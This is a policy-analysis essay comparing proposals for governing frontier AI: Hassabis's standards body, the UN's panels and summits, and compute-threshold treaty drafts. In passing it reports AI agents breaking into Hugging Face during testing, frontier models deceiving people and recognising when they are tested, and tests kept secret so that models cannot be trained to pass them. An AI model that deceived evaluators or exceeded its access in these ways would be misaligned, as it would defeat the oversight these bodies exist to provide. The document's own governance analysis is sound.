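Hassabis modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates brokerage firms in the United States. The industry pays for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. Hassabis wanted a similar arrangement for AI because the body would need enough money to hire excellent researchers and run large-scale tests. His essay proposes a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He went further in an interview with Axios. *Google DeepMind's Demis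 Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that independent members would form a majority.

Hassabis's body would resemble FINRA more in its funding and legal position than in its daily work, where the difference matters most. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call* points out that FINRA has little to do with vetting particular investments before they go on sale. Hassabis's body would spend much of its time testing products before release, which is closer to what a medicines regulator does.

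The plan would work as follows:

1. The standards body chooses a set of benchmarks and a cut-off. A model that reaches the cut-off is "Frontier-class", and its developer is a "Frontier Lab".
2. Frontier Labs voluntarily share such models with the body up to 30 days before release. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
3. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", passing them becomes a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States.
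4. If the danger grows, the body can tighten the system, and may coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs.

The tests would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. Hassabis wanted the body to revise them perhaps every quarter. It would at first consult the laboratories when designing the tests, but later write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass. Developers would also have to fix serious vulnerabilities found after release.

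Each stage has a different kind of condition. Compulsory testing would begin when the tests were good enough, whatever the models could do by then. If models became dangerous faster than researchers learned to test them, submission would remain voluntary during the most dangerous period. The slowdown would come "if the seriousness of the situation demands", but Hassabis did not say who would decide or what they would look at, so that condition is untestable. Only the cut-off for frontier models could become a number, which he left to a body that did not yet exist.

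Hassabis told Axios that he was thinking in terms of months and wanted the standards body running "before year-end". He cited the nearness of AGI and "warning shots" from AI's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks. Within 18 months, he said, open-source models that no government could control could have those abilities and pose much worse biological and nuclear threats. He also said that the Trump administration's sudden restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful models in June had been "a bit of a wake-up call". An export-control order had frozen the models overnight, and Anthropic had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. The company leaders therefore had a commercial reason to want a standards body, since they could plan around a regular test more easily than a surprise order.

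The review period of "up to" 30 days is a maximum, so a laboratory that handed over its model two days before release would still comply with the plan. A review before release also doesn't address accidents during development. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that month did so during OpenAI's own testing. The framework encourages laboratories to maintain strong internal security, but at that stage this would only be advice.

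### A cut-off that moves

Hassabis wanted the body to update its benchmark thresholds regularly "to keep pace with evolving AI capabilities". Developers run benchmarks on finished models, so his cut-off would reflect improvements from reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's perplexity measure misses. But a moving cut-off would cover different models than a fixed one would.

Suppose the standards body scores models from 0 to 100 and sets its first cut-off at 60. A year later, all the developers have better models. The fixed rule keeps the cut-off at 60, while the updated rule raises it to 80.

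| Model | Score | Fixed rule | Updated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, year one | 72 | Covered | Covered |
| Birch, year one | 63 | Covered | Covered |
| Cedar, year one | 45 | Exempt | Exempt |
| Alder, year two | 91 | Covered | Covered |
| Birch, year two | 84 | Covered | Covered |
| Cedar, year two | 70 | Covered | Exempt |

Cedar's second model is more capable than Birch's first, which had to go through testing a year earlier. The updated rule exempts Cedar's model because the leaders have moved further ahead. It compares a model with the best ones available, rather than with a set level of capability as the fixed rule does.

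Whether it is better to test only the leading models or every model above a fixed score depends on the danger. If the worry is about abilities nobody has seen before, testing the leading models makes sense, since new abilities will probably appear there first. A fixed cut-off would eventually cover hundreds of ordinary models, more than the testers could handle. But suppose a score of 62 is enough to help someone make a biological weapon. That ability remains dangerous when a better model comes out, and Cedar's second model has it but has never been tested.

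Hassabis's warning about open-source models applies to Cedar. If dangerous abilities reach freely available models about 18 months after they appear at the frontier, those models may be well below the frontier by then, and they would fall below a cut-off that has risen in the meantime. His essay exempts all non-frontier models, such as those of start-ups and universities. The standards body could deal with this by applying a second, fixed cut-off to every model for particular dangers, such as help with weapons. Hassabis did not propose this, though his plan does not rule it out.

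Testers also need to replace a benchmark with a harder one once several models score 98 or 99, because it no longer separates them. The same models might score 55 and 40 on the new test, so a cut-off of 40 could be stricter or more lenient than the old cut-off of 60. To compare the two, the testers would have to run older models on the new benchmark. They would also have to publish the results, or outsiders could not tell whether they had raised the threshold or only changed the scale.

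A developer close to the threshold might also prefer to score just below it. Hassabis expected the opposite, telling Axios that frontier status would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset". That seems plausible for a company selling to banks and governments while the duties are voluntary, but it will be less so once failing the test means losing the American market.

### From a federal watchdog to a self-regulator

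Within about a day, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had all commented favourably, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Elon Musk called it "a thoughtful framework overall". Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed with the direction but wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release. Axios compared such an agency to the Federal Aviation Administration in *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

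Three weeks later, on 5 August, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would give up running Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Google's page about Hassabis lists the same two titles, though some reports still describe him as the head of Google DeepMind, including NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang Convinced Trump Not To Set*. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory and the development of its Gemini models. Hassabis told staff that he felt AGI was "close at hand" and wanted time to influence what came next. He therefore has more time to promote his plan than he had in July, but is no longer directly in charge of the models it would slow down.

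In mid-August, White House officials briefed President Trump and several AI companies on a body like the one Hassabis had proposed. Other technology leaders and people inside the administration opposed the idea, and a draft executive order failed to win enough support.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then went ahead with a standards body without the government. Hassabis's essay had prompted their discussions, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies, as reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the companies had provisionally named the body the Standards Authority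 for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The authority would write rules for how laboratories test new models and report safety incidents, and for certifying outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. It would also turn the companies' public safety promises into practical benchmarks, and the founders were considering whether it should test models itself. They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run it, and had contacted Arati Prabhakar, a former director of the White House science office. These details come from ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), which relied on The Information.

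This keeps FINRA's funding model but loses most of its power. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the business, and a federal commission oversees it. Nobody would have to join the new authority, and as Stan notes, the companies had not set out how it would enforce anything. Under Hassabis's plan, voluntary testing was a step toward a legal requirement, but there is no obvious way to get there without the government.

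### The objections from Meta and Nvidia

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, each spoke to Trump against the federal version, and so did Musk, despite his praise in July. NDTV Profit, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that they mainly feared it would give more power to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But one person told about Zuckerberg's call said to Politico that he had not asked Trump to abandon the idea, only to appoint people who shared the president's preference for light regulation.

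The fear about concentrated power has some basis. The leading laboratories would supply most of the money and help write the first tests, which any newcomer that caught up with them would have to pass. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, had a similar worry about a related proposal, Amodei's request for a limited exemption from competition law so that laboratories could coordinate on safety. Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought such exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He warned that people could see it as "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

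Hassabis's design addresses part of this criticism. The tests would apply to the leading companies but not to small ones, and any organisation could become a Frontier Lab by building a good enough model. Open-source developers would have seats on the board, and a majority of its members would be independent. But these protections belong to the July plan. The authority that emerged in September is a project of the three companies that critics expected to benefit, and it has no federal overseer. Meta and Nvidia made a private authority more likely by helping to defeat the public version.

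Zuckerberg's second argument was about China. In an essay in August he wrote that a policy that delayed a model's release by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership". Hassabis's review would last almost exactly a month. Delay is a real drawback, but it would be shorter than the review itself if laboratories submitted models while they were still doing their own final tests, as they could under the plan. Zuckerberg would need to show that the review added a month to the schedule, and that a month made a lasting difference.

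He also argued that every laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and noted that Meta had slowed work on its Muse model without asking rivals to do the same. Huang thought the industry could be safe without slowing down, and said "we don't need new laws". In July he had organised a letter supporting open models, which he said give cybersecurity defenders more tools. Google signed the letter, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), so the company evidently saw no conflict between open models and testing the most powerful ones.

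Hassabis disagrees about incentives. He describes an intense commercial and geopolitical race in which frontier progress is outpacing people's understanding of the technology. The events of 2026 favor his view. Meta's delay shows that a company can act alone, but OpenAI complained of the competitive disadvantage when it paused training on its own. Incentives are not very dependable if they work only when a company is willing to fall behind.

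Other critics think the September plan is too weak. Stan reports that Bill Gates considered self-regulation insufficient for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. Hassabis might well agree, since his own plan had the government oversee the body from the start. When Amodei called for slower development in an essay on 12 September, Hassabis endorsed its direction, said the details needed work, and linked it to his own proposal for a standards body.

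### A first step, or a substitute?

Hassabis called the American body "a strong starting point for creating shared international standards" and hoped it would spur other countries to agree on how to manage the worst risks. The history of the IAEA gives this some support, since it too began as an American proposal and gained most of its powers later. An AI inspectorate would also need an agreed way to measure dangerous capabilities from the start, and none exists yet. If American testers developed reliable methods, an international agency could adopt them.

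His critics focus on China. Hassabis wants the rules to apply to frontier models from every country but does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit theirs, which TechCentral calls the plan's clearest gap. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* finds only one incentive in the plan, access to the American market. A Chinese company that sells mainly at home, or publishes its model for anyone to download, would lose little by staying out. China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries. In the Financial Times in July, Altman suggested a US-led international forum that would use access to both frontier models and markets to win compliance. Access to models would give other countries more reason to join, but not necessarily a rival that builds its own frontier models.

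The plan also covers only part of the work of one of the three institutions. The standards body would do some of what the IAEA-like monitor would do, but it would examine companies' products, while the monitor would have to look for dangerous projects, including secret ones. The plan includes nothing like the joint laboratory. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would keep competing to reach AGI, with a test before each release and possibly a coordinated slowdown. The plan also has no forum in which other countries would decide how to use AGI, though Hassabis still says that technologists should not settle such questions alone.

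The 2026 plan is therefore a possible first step towards one of the three institutions and a substitute, at least for now, for the other two. Hassabis had spoken warmly of the joint laboratory as recently as January, so he probably still wanted it. His remark at Davos that international cooperation was difficult suggests that he chose what he thought Washington might accept. That is a sensible reason to begin with an American body, but the plan sets no date, event or capability level at which other governments would share control. The IAEA took nearly thirteen years to gain most of its inspection work. If Hassabis is right about AGI, a body that starts with one country has much less time than that to become international.

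## Guterres and the United Nations' conditions for an agency

On 12 June 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's post on superintelligence, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that he "would be favorable" to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. He did not name a level of compute or capability that would make one necessary. He thought the warnings from AI developers were reason enough to begin. In November 2026 he was still citing such warnings but asking for something much looser than an agency.

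### Developers' warnings as a founding condition

Guterres began a press conference on a policy brief about lies and hate speech online by talking about AI. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, described the alarm bells over generative AI as deafening, and loudest from the people who had designed it. He said experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, and "we must take those warnings seriously". He probably had in mind a one-sentence statement of 30 May, signed by Altman and Hassabis, which was a little milder and asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

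China Daily's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023) quotes Guterres supporting an agency at the same press conference, though not in those opening remarks, and adds that he planned a high-level advisory body to prepare possible initiatives. He also told reporters that only member states, not the UN Secretariat, could create such an agency. Inquirer Business' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023) reported that he backed a proposal by AI executives, which is somewhat stronger than being favourable to an idea.

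Guterres went into more detail on 18 July, when the Security Council held its first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and gave three models for it: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Unlike the IAEA, the aviation organisation sets standards that countries apply through their own authorities, and the climate panel has no power over anybody. An entity "inspired by" all three could therefore be anything from an inspectorate to a committee that writes reports.

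Guterres wanted the entity to help countries benefit from AI, reduce its risks and run any monitoring they agreed on. But he also gave the Council reasons to doubt the nuclear comparison. Powerful models were already widely available to the public, private companies led the field, and AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could move around the world "leaving very little trace". Inspectors have no way to seal a file that thousands of people have downloaded, as they would a container of plutonium.

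Guterres argued for acting anyway, partly because of existing harms such as AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the UN's own peacekeeping operations. He also cited warnings from AI's creators that much bigger, possibly existential risks lay ahead. He said that ignoring those risks would be a dereliction of duty to present and future generations.

A large advantage of using developers' warnings as the condition for founding an agency is that governments don't have to wait for a disaster or agree on a test. Guterres's condition was met on the day he stated it. But people will act on a warning only if they believe it. In September 2026 President Trump called claims that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", and Guterres's argument included no measurement that could have settled the disagreement. A warning also doesn't help an agency decide which systems to inspect.

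### The Advisory Body puts the agency off

Guterres launched the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023 and called it "the starting point" in *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*. Its 39 members included technology executives, officials and academics from countries such as the United States, Russia and Japan, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*. Guterres had asked for options on global governance by the end of the year.

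The members' interim report, published that December, listed the jobs that global governance of AI would have to do, from assessing the science to holding countries to binding rules, but left open which institution should do them.

*Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), the final report of the UN's advisory body on AI, declined to recommend an agency for now. It said that if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated, states might have to consider a stronger institution with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement. This is the closest the UN has come to a written condition for founding an AI agency, but it leaves most details open, including how serious or concentrated the risks would have to be.

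"More serious" is a comparison with September 2024, but nobody measured how serious the risks were then. The condition also does not specify whether to count the danger before or after safeguards. Suppose a new model can design a dangerous virus, and its developer adds safeguards that block almost every request to do so. Two governments could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether the risk has grown, because one considers only the model's ability and the other takes the safeguards into account.

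"More concentrated" is even harder to interpret, because it could mean that a few companies or countries control the dangerous systems, or that most of the danger comes from one source, such as biological weapons. Either would make an inspectorate more practical, since inspectors would have fewer places to visit in the first case and fewer things to look for in the second. But these are different arguments for an agency, and they would lead to different kinds of agency.

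The decision belongs to member states, and the condition requires very little of them. A government that accepted that the risks had become more serious "might" have to consider an institution, but it would not have to do more than that.

Taken literally, the condition had probably been met by late 2026. OpenAI had rated a model Critical in cybersecurity, its agents had broken into another company, and a later panel of UN experts had warned, in a contribution the United Nations quotes, that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". Guterres described computing power, data and talent as the property of a handful of companies and countries. But the condition is untestable as a threshold, because a government that preferred to wait could reply that the risks were not yet serious enough, and nothing in the condition would prove it wrong.

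In remarks that the United Nations published in September 2024, Guterres said he fully supported the recommendations, which included a standards exchange, a data framework and a small AI office. He thereby agreed to delay an agency until the risks got worse, a stricter condition than his own in 2023, when he had considered the developers' warnings enough to justify starting on one.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

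In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance instead of an IAEA-style agency. The United Nations described the creation of the two bodies as a significant step forward.

Guterres proposed the Panel's 40 members to the General Assembly, and they serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Its job is to assess AI's capabilities, risks and effects from existing research, in reports that inform policy without prescribing it. Islands Business' *AI governance redefined to make human oversight count* quotes Guterres as saying that countries could move to "smarter, risk-based guardrails" once they understood what AI systems can and cannot do.

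The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its members warned about users' mental health, the use of AI as a destructive tool and the difficulty of controlling it. The United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) records Guterres's single lesson for governments: "Do not wait." He added that governments could no longer claim they did not know.

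The Dialogue, which does not cover military AI, met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with all 193 UN member states invited. According to the United Nations' *From AI to 'killer robots'*, Bengio told the meeting that tests had shown frontier models deceiving people and recognising when somebody was testing them. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

Neither body resembles the IAEA in what it can do:

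| | IAEA | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Professional inspectors and a board of 35 states | 40 independent experts | Governments, with companies, scientists and civil society |
| What they work from | States' declarations, measurements and site visits | Existing research | Discussion and the Panel's reports |
| What they can conclude | That a state has breached its obligations | That a risk exists or is growing | Nothing binding |
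| What has to follow | Reports to members, the General Assembly and the Security Council | Nothing | Nothing |

The Panel could still come close to declaring that AI had crossed a threshold, for example by reporting that a model can give a novice decisive help in making a known pathogen. But governments have not agreed that this ability, or any other, is a threshold, so the finding would have no legal effect. The Panel also has no right to test a company's unreleased models, so it would learn of the most dangerous abilities when the developer chose to publish them.

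Among UN bodies, only the Security Council could turn such a finding into an obligation, because the UN Charter allows it to identify a threat to peace and bind all members to a response. A European diplomat told Reuters in September 2026 that the risk of losing control of AI fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate". The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, can each veto a Council decision.

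### A treaty with a deadline

Guterres was much more specific about weapons than about the AI agency, for which he had given only the reason. In his July 2023 speech, he said he would call on states to conclude negotiations by 2026 on a legally binding ban. It would cover lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and that armies cannot use in compliance with the laws of war.

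Unlike a trigger, a deadline arrives on a fixed date, regardless of forecasts or whether the weapons have improved. Guterres also opposed waiting for harm, telling the Geneva meeting in July 2026, "let us not wait for atrocity to act" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

States missed the deadline for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms, held a five-day review conference in Geneva that ended early on 21 November 2026. They agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument, and a group of government experts will recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament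 chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, but acknowledged that Guterres had wanted one by the end of the year.

*Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, describes Guterres's deadline as one for *launching* negotiations, which is an easier target than the one in his speech. States missed this target too, since the conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

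The main obstacle was that the convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement. Activists accused Russia and the United States of doing so. A month earlier, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." His country was one of seven that had proposed a stronger mandate.

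The deadline did not produce a treaty, but it made the failure visible. Nakamitsu had to measure the outcome against it in public, and campaigners could point to a promise that named a year. Guterres's support for an AI agency has never been tested this way because it has no deadline.

### What Guterres asked for in 2026

Altman revived the idea of an IAEA for AI at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. At the same summit, Guterres said that AI's future could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires" and presented the Panel and the Dialogue as the UN's two decisive steps (United Nations, 2026). Both are weaker than the agency AI executives had proposed, an idea he had welcomed less than three years earlier.

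In Geneva that July, Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and shared methods to "evaluate and verify risks". He mentioned nuclear energy once, alongside aviation and medicine, as a technology that people trust because its makers are held accountable. He was no longer using the nuclear comparison to argue for an agency, only for accountability.

Guterres came nearest to naming a capability threshold on 16 September, a few days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown. He said that governments needed a shared understanding of how to develop AI safely, "while identifying when increasingly powerful systems may require stronger safeguards", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. He was reasonably asking governments to find the point at which stronger measures become necessary, but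 he didn't suggest where to look for it.

When reporters asked Guterres whether the following week's General Assembly would be a good occasion for an AI summit, he said there was no time to prepare one, though it would make sense "at the right moment". On 22 September, in his last address to the Assembly, he asked the leading AI countries to share information on new safety risks and cooperate on testing. He also wanted governments to create the conditions for "the responsible pacing of AI", according to Slodkowski's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026). The next day, at the Security Council meeting where Altman and Amodei spoke, the United States opposed a global regulatory body, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

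Two months later, on 23 November, Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres called on states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Later that day, his closing call asked states only to "begin discussions" on a framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

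The framework would include independent checks on advanced models and cross-border reporting of serious incidents, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. An IAEA for AI would do both, but Guterres wanted compatible national systems rather than a single one. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the framework as a structure within which countries could build their own safety institutions and stressed that it was neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

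That would help countries that have almost none. Gill cited figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. It would do less about frontier developers, which are mostly in countries that already have the experts.

At Bridgetown, Guterres repeated his condition in almost the same words as in June 2023, speaking again of a responsibility to "take those warnings seriously". But his proposal had shrunk from a UN entity that might resemble the IAEA to a set of compatible national systems. He has not said who would provide independent oversight. That oversight could still imply an agency, but Gill's description points to national bodies.

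### Bodies without powers

The UN can be criticised for settling for what it could get. Three years after Guterres spoke to the Security Council, the UN had created an advisory body, a scientific panel and an annual dialogue, none of which had the power to enter a data centre. *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*, a wire report on HeadTopics, calls international regulation of AI "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

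In June 2023, Guterres said that only member states could create an agency, and he was right about the law. The IAEA needed states to ratify its statute and consent to inspections, and no Secretary-General could have done either for them. Eisenhower, who proposed the IAEA, could also offer nuclear material and technology from the United States, whereas Guterres had no AI models to put under inspection.

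The reply explains why there is no agency, but not why Guterres stopped asking for one. A Secretary-General can propose things that states have not agreed to, as he did for autonomous weapons, where he also set a date. He could have published a draft statute for an AI agency or a compute threshold for governments to debate, but instead he endorsed a report that deferred the question.

In Guterres's defence, calls for the weapons treaty achieved little, even though it would have been narrower than an AI agency, 163 states had supported negotiating it, and diplomats had worked on the subject for more than a decade. A proposal to inspect American and Chinese laboratories would have started from a weaker position.

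Bodies without powers can also lead to stronger ones. The climate panel's first report, in 1990, helped bring about a climate treaty two years later. The IAEA grew in this way too, but its Statute provided for inspections from the start, so states could accept them without founding anything new. The Panel and the Dialogue have no such provision, so governments would have to negotiate nearly all of an inspectorate from the beginning.

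Some governments are looking for leverage that does not depend on the UN. Mottley argued at Bridgetown that a laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her country should be able to switch off an AI system as a condition of buying it. French President Emmanuel Macron wanted to make market access depend on accepting AI security principles. A country can impose either condition on its own, although one with a small market has little bargaining power.

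Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, before his one-year deadline expires in November 2027. He said he would advise his successor, whom states had not yet chosen, to make the control of AI a priority.

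## Researchers and campaigners who named explicit thresholds

In September 2026 Guterres asked governments to identify when powerful AI systems would need stronger safeguards. Researchers and campaigners had been proposing thresholds since 2023, mostly limits on training compute. These limits are specific enough to check, and several are so low that well-known models had already exceeded them when they were proposed. In October 2026 about 400 scientists instead called for an international body to oversee models that can carry out cyberattacks, regardless of how much compute was used to train them.

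### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are its weights. Predicting one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters after each prediction takes about twice as much arithmetic, or another 4 FLOP per parameter.

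Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^12 parameters (a trillion) on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens (15 trillion). The training compute is:

6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only the ones in use. If this model used a tenth of its parameters per token, the total would fall to 9 × 10^24.

An inspector can check the reported number of operations against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reached in practice, and the time they ran. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second, so a thousand of them running at 40% of that speed for 30 days do about 10^24 operations.

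Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training compute was about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and that of xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, was about 5 × 10^26. There are no comparable public estimates for the leading 2026 models whose developers keep the weights private.

### From a world monopoly to a licence

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed giving an international laboratory a monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would ban everybody else from training models above a suggested compute limit of 10^24 FLOP. Cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' training runs, would block any above the limit, and states would verify one another's enforcement.

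They justified the number as appropriate "given current levels of compute usage in frontier models", although GPT-4, released seven months earlier, had used about 20 times as much. The rest of the proposal helps explain the choice. The laboratory would begin with models at about GPT-4's level and try to make them safe before building anything stronger, so it would make little sense to let outsiders train at the same level. The proposers also thought testing finished models was not enough, because a system might improve rapidly during training.

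The paper also outlined two tiers. Training runs above a "Frontier Threshold" would face monitoring and audits by national authorities, and runs above a higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default. A month later, Miotti and Wasil (2023) gave numbers for a similar pair in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. They proposed a moratorium from 10^24 FLOP and a "danger" level from 10^21 FLOP. For runs between these levels, developers would have to show that they were following safeguards such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities.

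ControlAI, a campaign group that Miotti leads, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. Its premise is that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than people. The plan aims to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years, first through national laws and then through international institutions that would keep rival states from breaking the ban.

In a policy brief for the United States, ControlAI proposes requiring a licence to train any model above 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that would have covered GPT-4. A regulator would grant the licence only to developers that met its safety requirements. The threshold is ten times higher than in the 2023 proposals, which called for a ban rather than a licence. These changes may reflect what ControlAI thought Congress would accept, since the brief concerns American law rather than a treaty.

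*A Narrow Path* also proposes banning AI systems from improving other AI systems, a rule based on what an AI does rather than on its size. One reader on the forum where ControlAI posted the plan thought the ban would be either too unpopular to enact or too weak to help. ControlAI replied that it covered only systems "found via mathematical optimization" and would not affect most ordinary software. That description also fits nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT, as the reader suggested in a follow-up question.

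### The draft agreement of 2025

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It sets three limits:

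- No one may train a new model with more than **10^24 FLOP**.
- No one may use more than **10^23 FLOP** to train an existing model further.
- Anyone planning a run of more than **10^22 FLOP** has to declare it and get approval first.

For an approved run, the developer would show its training code and data to a technical body set up by the treaty. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before training began, and the technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. States would have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities open to inspection. This is much closer to IAEA safeguards than anything OpenAI or Hassabis had spelled out. It also goes further, since IAEA inspectors do not decide whether a reactor may start.

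Scher and colleagues set the 10^24 FLOP limit slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. They did not expect models under the limit to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted a margin to allow for better algorithms.

The 10^23 limit deals with models that people have already downloaded. Nobody can stop their use, but inspectors might prevent large changes to them. On a trillion-parameter model, the formula allows about 17 billion tokens of further training, roughly a thousandth of the 15 trillion in the example above. Reaching the monitoring level of 10^22 takes 16 H100s about a week, so hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Models of that size had also seemed harmless so far.

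None of these reasons shows how much compute it takes to build something dangerous. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* states, "How high is too high? Unfortunately, nobody knows." It describes the 10^24 FLOP limit as a gamble and compares setting it to driving through fog towards a cliff, where the right response is to brake. That is a reasonable argument for a low limit, but it would support 10^23 or 3 × 10^24 almost as well.

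### Limits that AI had already passed

The table lists the proposed limits alongside estimates for existing models. The 10^27 limit comes from *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

| Limit or model | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| *Miotti and Wasil: regulation* | *10^21* |
| *MIRI: declaration and approval* | *10^22* |
| *MIRI: ban on further training of existing models* | *10^23* |
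| *MAGIC, Miotti and Wasil, MIRI: ban on training* | *10^24* |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 5 × 10^24 |
| *ControlAI: training licence* | *10^25* |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 |
| *Keep the Future Human: ban on training* | *10^27* |

Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as the three bans at 10^24 would allow. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above that level in mid-2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts the number above 10^25 at about 30. Scher and colleagues point out that arms control treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Their draft is gentler because it would let people keep using existing models.

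Existing models have already passed 10^24 FLOP, so another developer exceeding that limit would not signal that the time for oversight has come. These proposals assume that it came before they were written. In the terms used for the IAEA, they treat the founding condition as already met and use 10^24 FLOP as a coverage threshold. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the situation "already clearly out-of-hand" and advises against taking smaller steps first.

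MIRI does not consider every model above the limit dangerous, and it believes that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the sense that concerns it. It argues that developers must stop before they train a dangerous system, because nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce one, and once it exists governments would have to control everyone who runs it.

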